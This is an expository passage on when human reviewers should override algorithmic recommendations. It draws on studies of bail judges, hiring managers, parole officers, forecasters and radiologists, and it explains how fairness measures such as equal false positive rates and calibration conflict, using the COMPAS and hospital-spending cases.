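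Only the official's reasons can show whether she was right to restore the woman's payments. She should be able to explain the rule's purpose and why stopping this woman's payments does not serve it. She should also be willing to restore payments for the next person with a court summons. If she is, the agency may as well add an exception for court appearances to the rule, so that later witnesses don't have to appeal.

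If a loan officer gives the reason for her decision only after the outcome is known, she can choose a reason that fits. If the borrower defaults, she can say she was being fair, and if he repays, she can say she had seen that he was a good risk.

### Discretion and like cases

The case for discretion is that people with the same recorded data may differ in ways that matter to the decision. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from Harris County, Texas, where magistrates decide whether a defendant can go free on a personal bond, without paying cash first, or must post a secured bond with a cash amount. One defendant's record showed that he had failed to appear in court, but he told the magistrate that he had been in custody somewhere else, and the magistrate released him on a personal bond. Two other defendants faced the same class of family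 assault charge. The one who had threatened a woman and slammed a car door on her ankle received a personal bond, while the one who had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old child did not.

The researchers studied 22,361 cases from 2020 to 2025, decided by 21 magistrates. For each magistrate, they used software to find all the short decision trees (sequences of yes-or-no questions about recorded facts) that reproduced the decisions about as well as possible. In roughly 18 percent of cases, none of the magistrate's trees gave the actual decision. This share ranged from 2 to 33 percent across magistrates.

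Manchanda and colleagues read the records of 100 such cases. They traced every one to an error on a form, information from outside the county, or details the magistrate knew that were missing from the database. This makes the odd decisions look much less arbitrary, but it doesn't show that they were good, because the study did not measure what the defendants did afterwards. Meehl's warning also applies to the researchers, because they were looking for explanations of decisions they already knew, and almost any hearing contains some detail that could serve as one.

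Consistency matters because people with the same relevant facts should get the same treatment, whoever handles their file. Crootof and colleagues accept that reviewers can easily go too far in tailoring decisions to individuals, since every case differs from every other in some way. Reviewers who tailor by default lose the fairness of treating like cases alike and the efficiency of general recommendations. When they introduce errors, they also lose the accuracy of a good algorithm.

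Harris County also shows this drawback. When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76 percent of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55 percent of the time, which the researchers call close to random guessing. Some mismatches may reflect real differences between the cases that the data don't record. But the researchers had already removed the cases that no tree could explain, and short trees reproduced at least 85 percent of the remaining decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. These magistrates mostly behaved as if they followed simple but different rules. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the models of two magistrates predicted opposite decisions in 94 percent of cases.

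Age is in the database, so a disagreement about how to treat young defendants is about general policy rather than private information. It makes a young man's chance of release depend on which magistrate is on duty. Individual circumstances can't justify that variation, but they can justify releasing the man who missed court because he was in custody, provided that the magistrate would do the same for others in his position.

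From the late 1980s, American federal judges normally had to sentence within a range set by guidelines that worked much like an algorithm. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. Crootof and colleagues cite judges' adjustments as an example of tailoring, because the guidelines do not take every mitigating factor into account. They also cite an observation that judges who depart from the range almost always go below it. Unusual facts should sometimes call for longer sentences, so this pattern suggests that many judges simply think the ranges are too harsh. If those judges are right, that is a reason to lower the ranges for everyone.

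The change also made sentences depend more on the judge. Using records of almost 400,000 defendants, the legal scholar Crystal Yang reported in 2014 that differences between judges in sentencing similar offenders had doubled since the guidelines became advisory. Some defendants gained a judge who could consider what the guidelines had left out, but others received a longer sentence than another judge in the same courthouse would have given them.

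## What judges, managers and doctors achieve when they adjust recommendations

Bail hearings are well suited to testing whether officials improve on an algorithm when they depart from it. American judges decide millions of these cases, often under laws that require them to predict only how the defendant will behave before trial, and many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. But the main studies seem to contradict each other. An algorithm chose better than most judges in New York and another large city, while one did worse than the judge in a randomised trial in Wisconsin.

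### A simulation in New York

Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on the records of past defendants in New York City and estimated the effects of letting it decide who was released before trial. If it had jailed as many people as the judges did, but picked those with the highest predicted risk, crime would have fallen by up to 24.8 percent. It could instead have jailed up to 42 percent fewer people without increasing crime.

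Suppose judges jail 250 of 1,000 defendants, and 100 of the 750 they release commit a crime. With the largest gains in the simulation, a policy that still jailed 250 people would reduce the number who commit a crime to about 75. A policy that kept that number at about 100 would jail only 145 people.

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. This model has only the recorded facts, so it can't use the judges' private information, but its decisions also don't vary with mood or a defendant's appearance. Its decisions were better than the judges' own. The researchers concluded that judges respond to noise as if it were a signal, and that this inconsistency harms their decisions more than their private information improves them.

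The simulation does not show what judges achieve when they have the algorithm's advice and can override it. In the simulation, the algorithm makes every decision, and the real judges had never seen its predictions.

### Sixty-two judges with a risk tool

In a 2023 working paper, Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided with algorithmic advice in one city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a recommendation to release or detain and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. The judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain.

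At equal release rates, the judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points (about 15 percent) higher than the tool's would have. An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the tool and 10 percent did better. These shares are the same in the version Angelova and colleagues published in 2025. About 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random.

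Among the 83 percent of defendants whom judges released, 15.9 percent missed a court date or faced a new arrest. If judges had released everyone, the figure would have been an estimated 14.7 percent. Keeping the riskiest defendants in jail should make the rate among those released lower than the rate for everyone. As a group, these judges ended up with a higher rate, which helps to explain how a judge can do worse than chance.

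Some of these estimates are rough. The 14.7 percent depends on extrapolation and has a standard error of one percentage point, and the share of judges who do worse than chance could plausibly be from about 40 to 97 percent. The finding that most judges did worse than the tool is much more certain. The tool simply added up points for age, criminal history and similar facts. When the researchers replaced it with a machine-learning model that used the same facts, misconduct fell by another 0.4 percentage points and the share of judges who did worse rose to 95 percent.

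### What the better judges attended to

Some judges were consistently better than others. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Judges who seemed one point worse than the tool in the earlier half were, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the later half, so the differences were not just luck.

Because the estimate for any single judge is still noisy, the researchers split the judges into two groups. The weaker group contained those with at least a 90 percent chance of being worse than the tool, and the better group contained everyone else. Misconduct was 1.5 points lower in the better group than it would have been under the tool, and 3.5 points higher in the weaker group.

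A judge's experience, sex, party, law degree and frequency of overrides did not clearly predict which group she would be in. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this was the only clear result among eight comparisons, so it may be a coincidence.

The better and weaker judges treated the facts that the tool used, such as criminal history, in almost the same way. When the researchers repeated the imitation exercise for each group, the two imitations performed about equally well. The better judges outperformed their imitation, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The imitations had only the tool's facts, so the difference between the groups probably came from how the judges used other information.

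Most of the other information the judges had was also in the report, which listed facts that the tool ignored. The judges generally made up their minds before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. The weaker judges were less likely than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact did much to predict misconduct. They were more likely to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or whom a pretrial officer had described as a threat, although both facts did predict misconduct.

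The weaker judges also became stricter after handling the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Over the next four shifts, they released 5.6 percentage points fewer of the unrelated defendants who came before them, while the better judges hardly changed. Such a case usually gives the judge no feedback on her own decisions, because a different judge released the defendant. Across all the judges, misconduct among the people they released afterwards did not measurably fall.

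In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, and less on demographics such as race. They were about 9 percentage points more likely to impose conditions related to drugs or alcohol and 13 points more likely to order supervision. The weaker judges were 10 points more likely to require money.

These conditions complicate the claim that the better judges were better at prediction. If a judge sends an addicted defendant for treatment and he stays out of trouble, the treatment may be the reason. The misconduct rate among her defendants would then fall even though her predictions had not improved. She would still have done something useful that the tool could not, because it never recommended treatment.

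Public scrutiny did not make the judges use the tool better. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote. They soon returned to their usual behavior, and defendants' misconduct barely changed.

### The trial in Wisconsin

The Dane County trial used the Public Safety Assessment, which calculates scores from age and nine facts about criminal history. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond, a promise to return to court that requires no payment. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compared the recommendations with the judge's decisions.

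| | Judge not shown the recommendation | Judge shown the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Tool chose cash, judge chose a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool chose a signature bond, judge chose cash | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendations in 69.9 percent of cases when the judge had not seen them and in 75.5 percent when the judge had. The judge required cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way, so seeing the recommendations had more effect on which people had to pay bail than on how many did.

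To find out whether the changes improved decisions, Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of mistake: giving a signature bond to somebody who then misbehaves, and requiring cash from somebody who would have behaved well on a signature bond. The second kind cannot be observed because of selective labels.

The trial's design offers a way round the problem. Let *H* be the share of all arrestees who would behave well on a signature bond. Nobody knows *H*, but it should be about the same in both halves of the trial, because chance decided which cases went into which half. Let *g* be the share of arrestees who received a signature bond and behaved well, and *s* the share who received one and misbehaved. The judge must have asked for cash needlessly in the remaining H − g, so the total mistake rate is

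s + (H − g)

When we subtract one half's mistake rate from the other's, *H* cancels out.

In the counts that Imai and colleagues published for missed court dates, *s* was 23.12 percent without the scores and 23.31 percent with them, while *g* was 51.64 percent without them and 51.05 percent with them. The scores therefore raised the judge's mistake rate by 0.19 + 0.59, or about 0.8 percentage points. With 1,891 cases, this simple comparison has a margin of error of about plus or minus seven points, so "no significant improvement" is compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm.

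The tool never decided a case by itself, but its recommendations can be compared with the judge's decisions in cases where the two differed. In the half of the trial without the printout, the tool would have recommended cash bail in 195 cases where the judge gave a signature bond. If 40 percent of these people missed court (an invented figure), the tool would have been right about 78 of them and wrong about 117, so following it would have added a net 39 mistakes.

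In another 89 cases, the judge required cash bail but the tool did not recommend it, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved without it. To make up for the 39 mistakes, the tool would have had to be right about at least 64 of the 89. Ben-Michael and colleagues use similar reasoning to set limits on how well the tool could have done. Even allowing for the unknown outcomes, it made significantly more mistakes than the judge about missed court dates and new violent crimes, mainly by recommending cash bail unnecessarily. A large language model used in place of the judge also did worse than the judge.

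### Why the bail studies can all be right

The Wisconsin tool would have recommended cash bail in 36.5 percent of cases, while the judge required it in 25.2 percent. The mistake rate weighs both kinds of mistake equally, and only about 30 percent of arrestees missed court. Someone with a 40 percent risk of missing court is still likely to appear, so requiring cash from him will probably count as a mistake, even if the tool correctly rates him as riskier than most.

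A tool can therefore rank people by risk better than a judge and still make more mistakes, because the formula that turns its risk scores into recommendations is harsher. The studies of New York and the mid-Atlantic city removed this effect by holding the release rate fixed. Imai and colleagues suggest that the Wisconsin recommendations may be unnecessarily severe unless a new crime is considered harmful enough. If so, the county could make the formula more lenient without changing the risk scores.

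The judges also differed. According to Raji and Liu, the Wisconsin trial had only one judge, and if one judge in ten is better than the tool, we can learn little about the others from a single judge. This judge also sometimes heard from lawyers on both sides, whereas in the mid-Atlantic city prosecutors almost never attended and defence lawyers added very little.

Finally, the trial compares a judge who has the tool with one who doesn't, while Angelova and colleagues compare judges who have the tool with the tool alone. As with the fake hotel reviews, advice can improve people's decisions even if they still do worse than the algorithm.

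Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their wider review that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. But Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that some judges responded strongly. It used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, who may, for instance, expect less blame for releasing someone if the tool advised it. This would also help explain why judges followed recommendations more closely before an election, and it would apply whether or not the recommendation was accurate.

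### Hiring managers and parole officers

Employers can track the people they hire, which makes it easier to check whether a manager had good reason to overrule a test. In a 2018 paper, Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test graded applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire anyone they chose. New employees stayed about 15 percent longer after the firms introduced the test.

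The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available, or a red applicant while a green or yellow one was available. If managers made exceptions because they had noticed something valuable in an interview, the people they hired this way should have stayed at least as long as the applicants they passed over. But among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who made more exceptions hired employees who left sooner.

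Employers also value speed, so a manager might accept a shorter stay from a faster worker. Where firms recorded output per hour, the researchers found no sign that managers were making this trade-off. But how often managers made exceptions was not randomly assigned, so those who made many may have differed in other ways that affected how long workers stayed.

Parole officers in Georgia seem to have done better. The state's tool scores each parolee from 1 to 10 and recommends standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8, and specialised supervision above that. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examined 8,352 cases near the cutoffs between these levels.

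| Officer's decision | Cases | Arrested again within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the tool | 6,157 | 62% |
| Chose stricter supervision | 1,254 | 55% |
| Chose lighter supervision | 941 | 63% |

Raw arrest rates could mislead because officers chose which parolees to treat differently. Assamidanov and Powell therefore relied on what they describe as random assignment of parolees to officers, some of whom override recommendations more often than others. They still found that stricter supervision led to fewer arrests, while lighter supervision made no significant difference.

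The stricter overrides may have worked because the officers noticed dangers that the tool had missed. But closer supervision may also have prevented crimes by people who were no riskier than their scores suggested. To test which explanation is right, the state would have to give the same extra supervision to parolees whom the officers had not chosen for it. The lighter overrides are easier to defend, since the officers seem to have saved effort without causing more arrests.

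### Sales forecasts and the size of an adjustment

Companies that make and sell goods have some of the best records of human adjustments. Software forecasts demand for each product from past sales, and a planner can raise or lower the figure before the company decides how much to produce. The company later learns how much customers bought, so it can measure the original forecast's error even when the planner changed the figure. This makes selective labels much less of a problem than in court.

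In 2009 Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues published an analysis of more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. At three of the companies, planners' adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average. Large adjustments helped most, while small ones often made the forecasts worse. At the fourth company, a retailer, adjustments generally made forecasts less accurate.

The size of an adjustment probably matters because it reflects the planner's reason. Suppose the software predicts sales of 1,000 boxes of cereal. One planner may raise this to 1,600 because she knows that a supermarket has agreed to a half-price promotion, which the software can't learn from past sales. Another planner changes 1,000 to 1,030 because the figure looks slightly low. His impression is based on sales history that the software has already used, so he is likely to be adding noise.

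Planners wouldn't do better by making all their adjustments larger. If the second planner raised his forecast to 1,600 on the same vague impression, he would do far more damage. A company could get most of the benefit by asking planners to change the forecast only when they can name an event it doesn't take into account.

Planners' downward adjustments also improved accuracy more often than their upward ones, which were more likely to go in the wrong direction. Wishful thinking is an obvious explanation, though planners may also fear running out of stock more than having too much. Regular feedback evidently did not correct this bias, perhaps because planners did not check which of their adjustments had worked, even though their companies had the data.

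### Doctors with information that the algorithm lacks

A doctor may have information that an algorithm lacks and still make worse decisions than the algorithm. In 2023, Rohan Alur and colleagues tested whether doctors had such information about emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. They compared patients who were indistinguishable by a standard screening score but whom doctors had treated differently. The doctors' decisions predicted what happened to these patients, so the doctors must have known something that the score did not capture. But the score was arguably still more accurate than the doctors overall.

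Angelova and colleagues cite research on treatment guidelines with similarly mixed results. Jason Abaluck and colleagues found that measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most departures from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Many doctors chose no better than at random. But Amy Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other people to follow guidelines on medication. They may be acting on better knowledge, or they may be overconfident.

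Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz ran the most informative experiment on combining the two kinds of information, and published their first results in 2023. They asked 180 radiologists to assess chest X-rays under four conditions, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI had seen only the X-rays, so the history was information that only the radiologists could use.

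Seeing the patient's history made the radiologists more accurate. The AI's predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, although the AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The predictions improved accuracy when they were close to 0 or 100 percent and reduced it when they were uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own view. They also treated it as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same image. Suppose one patient in ten has pneumonia, and a radiologist sees a shadow that raises her estimate to 60 percent. The AI also gives 60 percent. If both estimates are based on the same shadow, hers should stay at about 60. If she treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, the usual rule for combining evidence raises hers to 95 percent.

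Because of these errors, the researchers concluded that hospitals would usually do better to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist, and rarely to a radiologist with AI advice. That conclusion depends on radiologists continuing to make the same mistakes. The experiment gave participants little chance to learn when the AI was reliable, but radiologists who used it every day might gradually learn this.

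In *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, a study of people who could consult a statistical model, the ability to tell when the model would help was strongly correlated with forecasting accuracy. Giving weak reviewers an algorithm may therefore help them less than an organisation hopes, because they may also be the worst at judging when to use it.

### What caseworkers say about the scores

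Most of these studies infer reviewers' reasoning from their decisions. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) instead uses verbatim transcripts of discussions in which caseworkers in Douglas County decided whether a family needed an investigation.

The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. This can be sensible, because if the average family scores 10 out of 20, a score of 11 gives a caseworker little reason to change their mind, while a score of 20 is at least a reason to reread the file.

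But even when the caseworkers discussed a score, they seldom changed their decision to match it. They were not opposed to algorithms in principle, but when they disagreed with the tool, they said it relied too much on the past, gave certain risk factors too much weight, or lacked context.

Every score leaves out some context, including the good ones, so caseworkers can't use that complaint to decide which scores to reject. They would give a better reason by naming the missing fact, such as that the violent partner in the old reports has moved to another state, and explaining why it should change the decision. Eiermann and colleagues did not set out to measure whether the caseworkers' disagreements protected children, and caseworkers could use the same stock phrase to justify a good override or a bad one.

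A tool may also help people who don't follow it. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran a randomised trial in child protection and reported that children were less likely to suffer serious injuries when workers could see a risk score. The workers' decisions did not move closer to the tool's predictions. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised the family's history and left the workers free to concentrate on the new allegation. If they are right, how often workers agree with a score is a poor measure of how useful it is.

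### Models that read the notes

The bail, hiring and parole algorithms in these studies all used a short list of recorded facts. Much of the information that only human reviewers had was in police accounts, medical notes and interviews, which older software could not use. Language models can read such text, so some of this information may no longer be available only to reviewers.

In 2023 Lavender Yao Jiang and colleagues described a language model they had trained on millions of notes from NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. They built it partly to predict which patients would be readmitted within thirty days. In a test on 20 cases, six doctors typically identified half of the readmissions and raised false alarms for about 11 percent of the other patients. At the same false alarm rate, the model identified about 82 percent of the readmissions.

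Peter Brodeur and colleagues tested how well OpenAI's o1, a general language model, diagnoses patients, in work first posted in 2024 and extended in 2025. They gave it the written records of real emergency patients in Boston, in the order the information had arrived. At the first stage, when the records contained the least information, the model gave the right diagnosis or a very close one in about two thirds of cases, compared with about half for two experienced doctors.

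Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures probably understate what software can now do with a written record. But the doctors in the Boston comparison, like the software, worked only from the text. We can learn little from it about what doctors gain at the bedside, where they can ask another question or see that a patient is grey and sweating before anyone writes it down.

Courts are further behind in using machine learning. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that most risk tools in use still rely on older statistical methods, and that the evidence on whether machine learning predicts crime better is mixed. They think one reason for the mixed evidence is that the tools use so few facts, since machine learning gains most from rich material such as text, sound and video. But access to a language model isn't enough, since the one in the Wisconsin comparison performed poorly.

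Better data could fill some of the gaps that, according to Manchanda and colleagues, explain the puzzling decisions in Harris County. If the counties linked their databases, software could take account of charges elsewhere. A model could also process a transcript of the hearing, but only after the defendant had spoken, and somebody would still have to ask him why he missed court.

As the software uses more information, reviewers will need to adjust its output less. In the earlier model, the loan officer did best to apply a quarter of the difference she perceived. Suppose the lender's software starts to process applicants' letters and bank statements, and the variance of the facts it lacks falls from 1 to 0.25. If the variance of the noise in her impressions stays at 3, she should now apply only about 8 percent of the difference. If she keeps applying a quarter, the average error will be about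 0.33, compared with 0.25 if she left every score alone.

She may not notice that anything has changed, because Brook will still tell her, as convincingly as ever, that he is back on full pay. But the software's score will already reflect the salary paid into his account, so if she lowers it for that reason, she will be counting the same fact twice.

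## What counts as bias when the statistics are accurate

Better data could make the software's estimate for Brook more accurate, but it won't settle Clarke's complaint. People in her postcode do default more often, and she objects to the lender acting on that fact.

The Los Angeles water and power department once made female employees pay about 15 percent more into their pension fund than men on the same salary, because women on average live longer and so draw their pensions for longer. Nobody disputed the statistics. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court still ruled that this was illegal sex discrimination, because the law protects individuals and many women die younger than the average man.

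According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, "algorithmic bias" has become shorthand for many problems, from how developers frame a task to how they deploy the software.

### Four faults with one name

| Fault | Example | Is the prediction accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| The records mismeasure the outcome | Arrests stand in for crimes | For arrests, but not for crimes |
| The developer chose a bad target | Health spending stands in for health need | For spending, but not for need |
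| The software makes more mistakes about one group | Face matching works less well for Black women | Less so for that group |
| The groups really differ, but acting on the difference is wrong | Clarke's postcode, or the Los Angeles pensions | Yes |

Only the last of these fully fits the description "statistically accurate but unacceptable".

When arrest records are incomplete, it is easy to mistake a difference in policing for a difference in crime. Suppose 1,000 people leave jail in each of two districts, and 300 in each commit another crime. If police catch 60 percent of the offenders in one district and 30 percent in the other, they will make 180 arrests in the first and 90 in the second. Software that predicts an 18 percent risk in the first district and a 9 percent risk in the second will pass any calibration test that uses arrest records, even though people in both districts reoffend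 at the same rate. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, raises this problem about her own data. She cites FBI figures showing that the police solved only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes, and warns that fairness tests may mislead if offenders from some groups are caught more often.

Crootof and colleagues also count unequal error rates as bias, and suggest that European and Colorado lawmakers may have been thinking of such errors when they required a person to verify face matches. A reviewer addressing this kind of bias is doing ordinary error correction, and if she knows that the software makes more mistakes about Black women, she can check their matches most carefully.

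In Clarke's case, the reviewer would instead have to set aside a correct prediction and perhaps accept more defaults. An instruction to "correct bias" could mean either task, so a reviewer who has only checked for false matches could honestly report that she had followed it.

### Health spending in place of health need

The best-documented case of a badly chosen target comes from American hospitals. Many of them use software to select patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) examined one widely used product using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

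The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, without using race. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5 percent of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Spending was a poor guide to need because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers suggest other reasons for the lower spending, such as difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination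 by doctors.

To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. They also trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the target.

| What the model predicted | Black share of the highest-risk 3 percent | Share of all costs in that group |
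|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Predicting a new measure that combined health with cost reduced this excess to 7,758.

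People can object to the original software without an unusual theory of justice. A hospital that wanted to help its sickest patients was choosing the wrong people, and it could fix much of the problem by predicting something other than costs. But the programme was also partly meant to save money, and a hospital that cared only about that would have had reason to predict costs, so the choice of target was not simply a mistake.

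### Why fairness measures conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS, a risk tool used by American courts, of bias against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. The developer replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups, since about the same share of high-risk defendants in each group went on to reoffend. Both sides' figures were broadly accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* credits this dispute with starting the literature on algorithmic fairness.

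A hypothetical tool flags people as high-risk in two groups of 3,000 each. The outcome it predicts occurs in 40 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B. In both groups, 60 percent of the people flagged have the outcome, and the tool misses 30 percent of all the people who have it.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the outcome | 1,200 | 600 |
| Have it, and the tool flags them | 840 | 420 |
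| Have it, but the tool misses them | 360 | 180 |
| Don't have it, but the tool flags them | 560 | 280 |
| Don't have it (total) | 1,800 | 2,400 |
| False positive rate | 31% | 12% |

The false positive rate is the share of people *without* the outcome whom the tool flags. It is 560/1,800 (31%) in group A and 280/2,400 (12%) in group B. People without the outcome are therefore far more likely to be flagged if they belong to group A, even though a flag is equally reliable in both groups.

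Chouldechova shows that this is unavoidable. Let *p* be the base rate, *v* the share of flagged people who have the outcome, and *m* the share of true cases the tool misses. In a group of *N* people, the tool correctly flags p(1 − m)N. For every person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − v)/v people wrongly. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives

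false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Group A's false positive rate is 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.7, or about 31 percent. Group B's is 0.2/0.8 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.7, or about 12 percent. Only the first factor differs between the groups, and it is 2.67 times as large for A, so A's false positive rate must also be 2.67 times as high.

In the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, the recorded rate of reoffending was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. If *v* and *m* had each been the same for both groups, this difference in base rates alone would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

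A developer can make the false positive rates equal, but only by giving up something else. One way is to flag fewer people in group A. To bring group A's rate down to group B's, the tool has to stop flagging 350 of the 560 people it flags wrongly. If it can't distinguish them from the people it flags correctly, it must clear 875 people to remove those 350 wrong flags, and the other 525 will have the outcome. It would then miss 74 percent of the true cases in group A instead of 30 percent. Chouldechova finds that COMPAS would have had to miss about 70 percent of Black reoffenders to equalise the rates this way.

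A developer can also equalize the error rates by setting a different threshold for each group, but flags will then be correct more often in one group than in the other. If the tool misses 30 percent of true cases and has a false positive rate of 20 percent in both groups, 70 percent of the people it flags in group A will have the outcome, but only 47 percent of those in group B. Chouldechova thinks this may be the best option in some cases.

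Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related theorem about scores rather than flags. They set three conditions:

- Scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who don't have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

A tool can meet all three only if its predictions are perfect or the base rates are equal, and it can come close only if one of those conditions is nearly met. The theorem also applies to scores that people assign, so a lender can't avoid the conflict by handing its decisions to loan officers.

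Some scholars think this result has received too much attention. Green and Hu, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, say that calling it an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021), Green argues that the conflict arises when analysts study a decision procedure in isolation, and he would rather start with the inequalities around it. A court taking this approach might ask why one group misses more hearings, and pay for bus fares and reminders, before debating whom to detain. But it would still have to decide what to do with its current defendants.

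### One file at a time

Reviewers who see one case at a time will have trouble detecting this kind of bias, even with good information about each case. In the spending case, the hospital referred every patient with a score above the 55th percentile to a doctor, who received details from the medical records and decided whether to consider the patient for the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. The figure would have been 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9 percent.

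Eligibility rules also affected who enrolled, so the doctors may not deserve all the blame. The problem was easy for them to miss. A doctor whose patient has four chronic conditions and a score at the 70th percentile has no reason to find the score odd. She would need to compare it with the scores of many equally sick white patients to see that it was low.

Even with those figures, she would need to know what counts as unfair. Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about this, which makes it hard for anyone to correct bias. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems to protect fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination. Yet Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, find that the Act mentions fairness only five times and doesn't define it in its binding part. In their reading, overseers are supposed to counteract unfair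 outputs. They concede that this "may be a high expectation", since overseers can lack the time or knowledge to challenge a system or may rely on it too much.

In one of their examples, a police officer reviews software's analysis of airline passengers before deciding whether to investigate someone. She may find a plausible reason for suspicion in every file and still be stopping innocent members of one nationality three times as often as innocent passengers of other nationalities. She can't use the table of groups A and B to decide whether this is bias either, because she would first have to choose between equally reliable flags and equal false positive rates.

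A reviewer may break the law by applying the standard she chooses. If the loan officer accepts a 20 percent risk from members of Clarke's ethnic group but not from anyone else, she is treating applicants differently because of their ethnicity, which the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally forbids. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also bars employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests for different races or sexes.

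American law has also long banned some practices because they disproportionately exclude one group without a good business reason, even unintentionally. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing that principle. A loan officer can't be expected to work out from Clarke's file what the law now requires of the lender.

### What a reviewer can recognise

People can still notice some things in a single file that statistical tests would miss. Suppose a judge in a state that has legalised cannabis sees that two of a defendant's three convictions were for possessing it. The software counts all three, and the cannabis convictions may even help to predict another arrest, but the judge can reasonably decide that the court should no longer hold them against him. A probation officer who knows that police once arrested everyone on a certain street corner can tell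 from the address and date that a record is tainted.

Crootof and colleagues list this among the strengths of human decision-makers, who absorb social norms that are hard to express in code. People can also respond at once when norms change, whereas a lender that predicts defaults over two years has to train its software on loans that are at least two years old, and usually on many older ones. Crootof warned in an earlier article that putting law into code could make it harder for the law to develop.

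This is a good reason to let reviewers object to what they see, but their objections can address only part of the problem. Clarke's officer can recognise her postcode as a proxy, a fact that stands in for ethnicity. The officer is less likely to recognise a proxy that the software has built from forty harmless-looking items, and Crootof and colleagues say that proxies are often hard to detect. The doctors had no false entry to find, because every bill in the spending data was genuine.

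People absorb a society's prejudices as well as its better norms, and they change their minds at different times. Judges may therefore treat old cannabis convictions as inconsistently as the Harris County magistrates treated young defendants.

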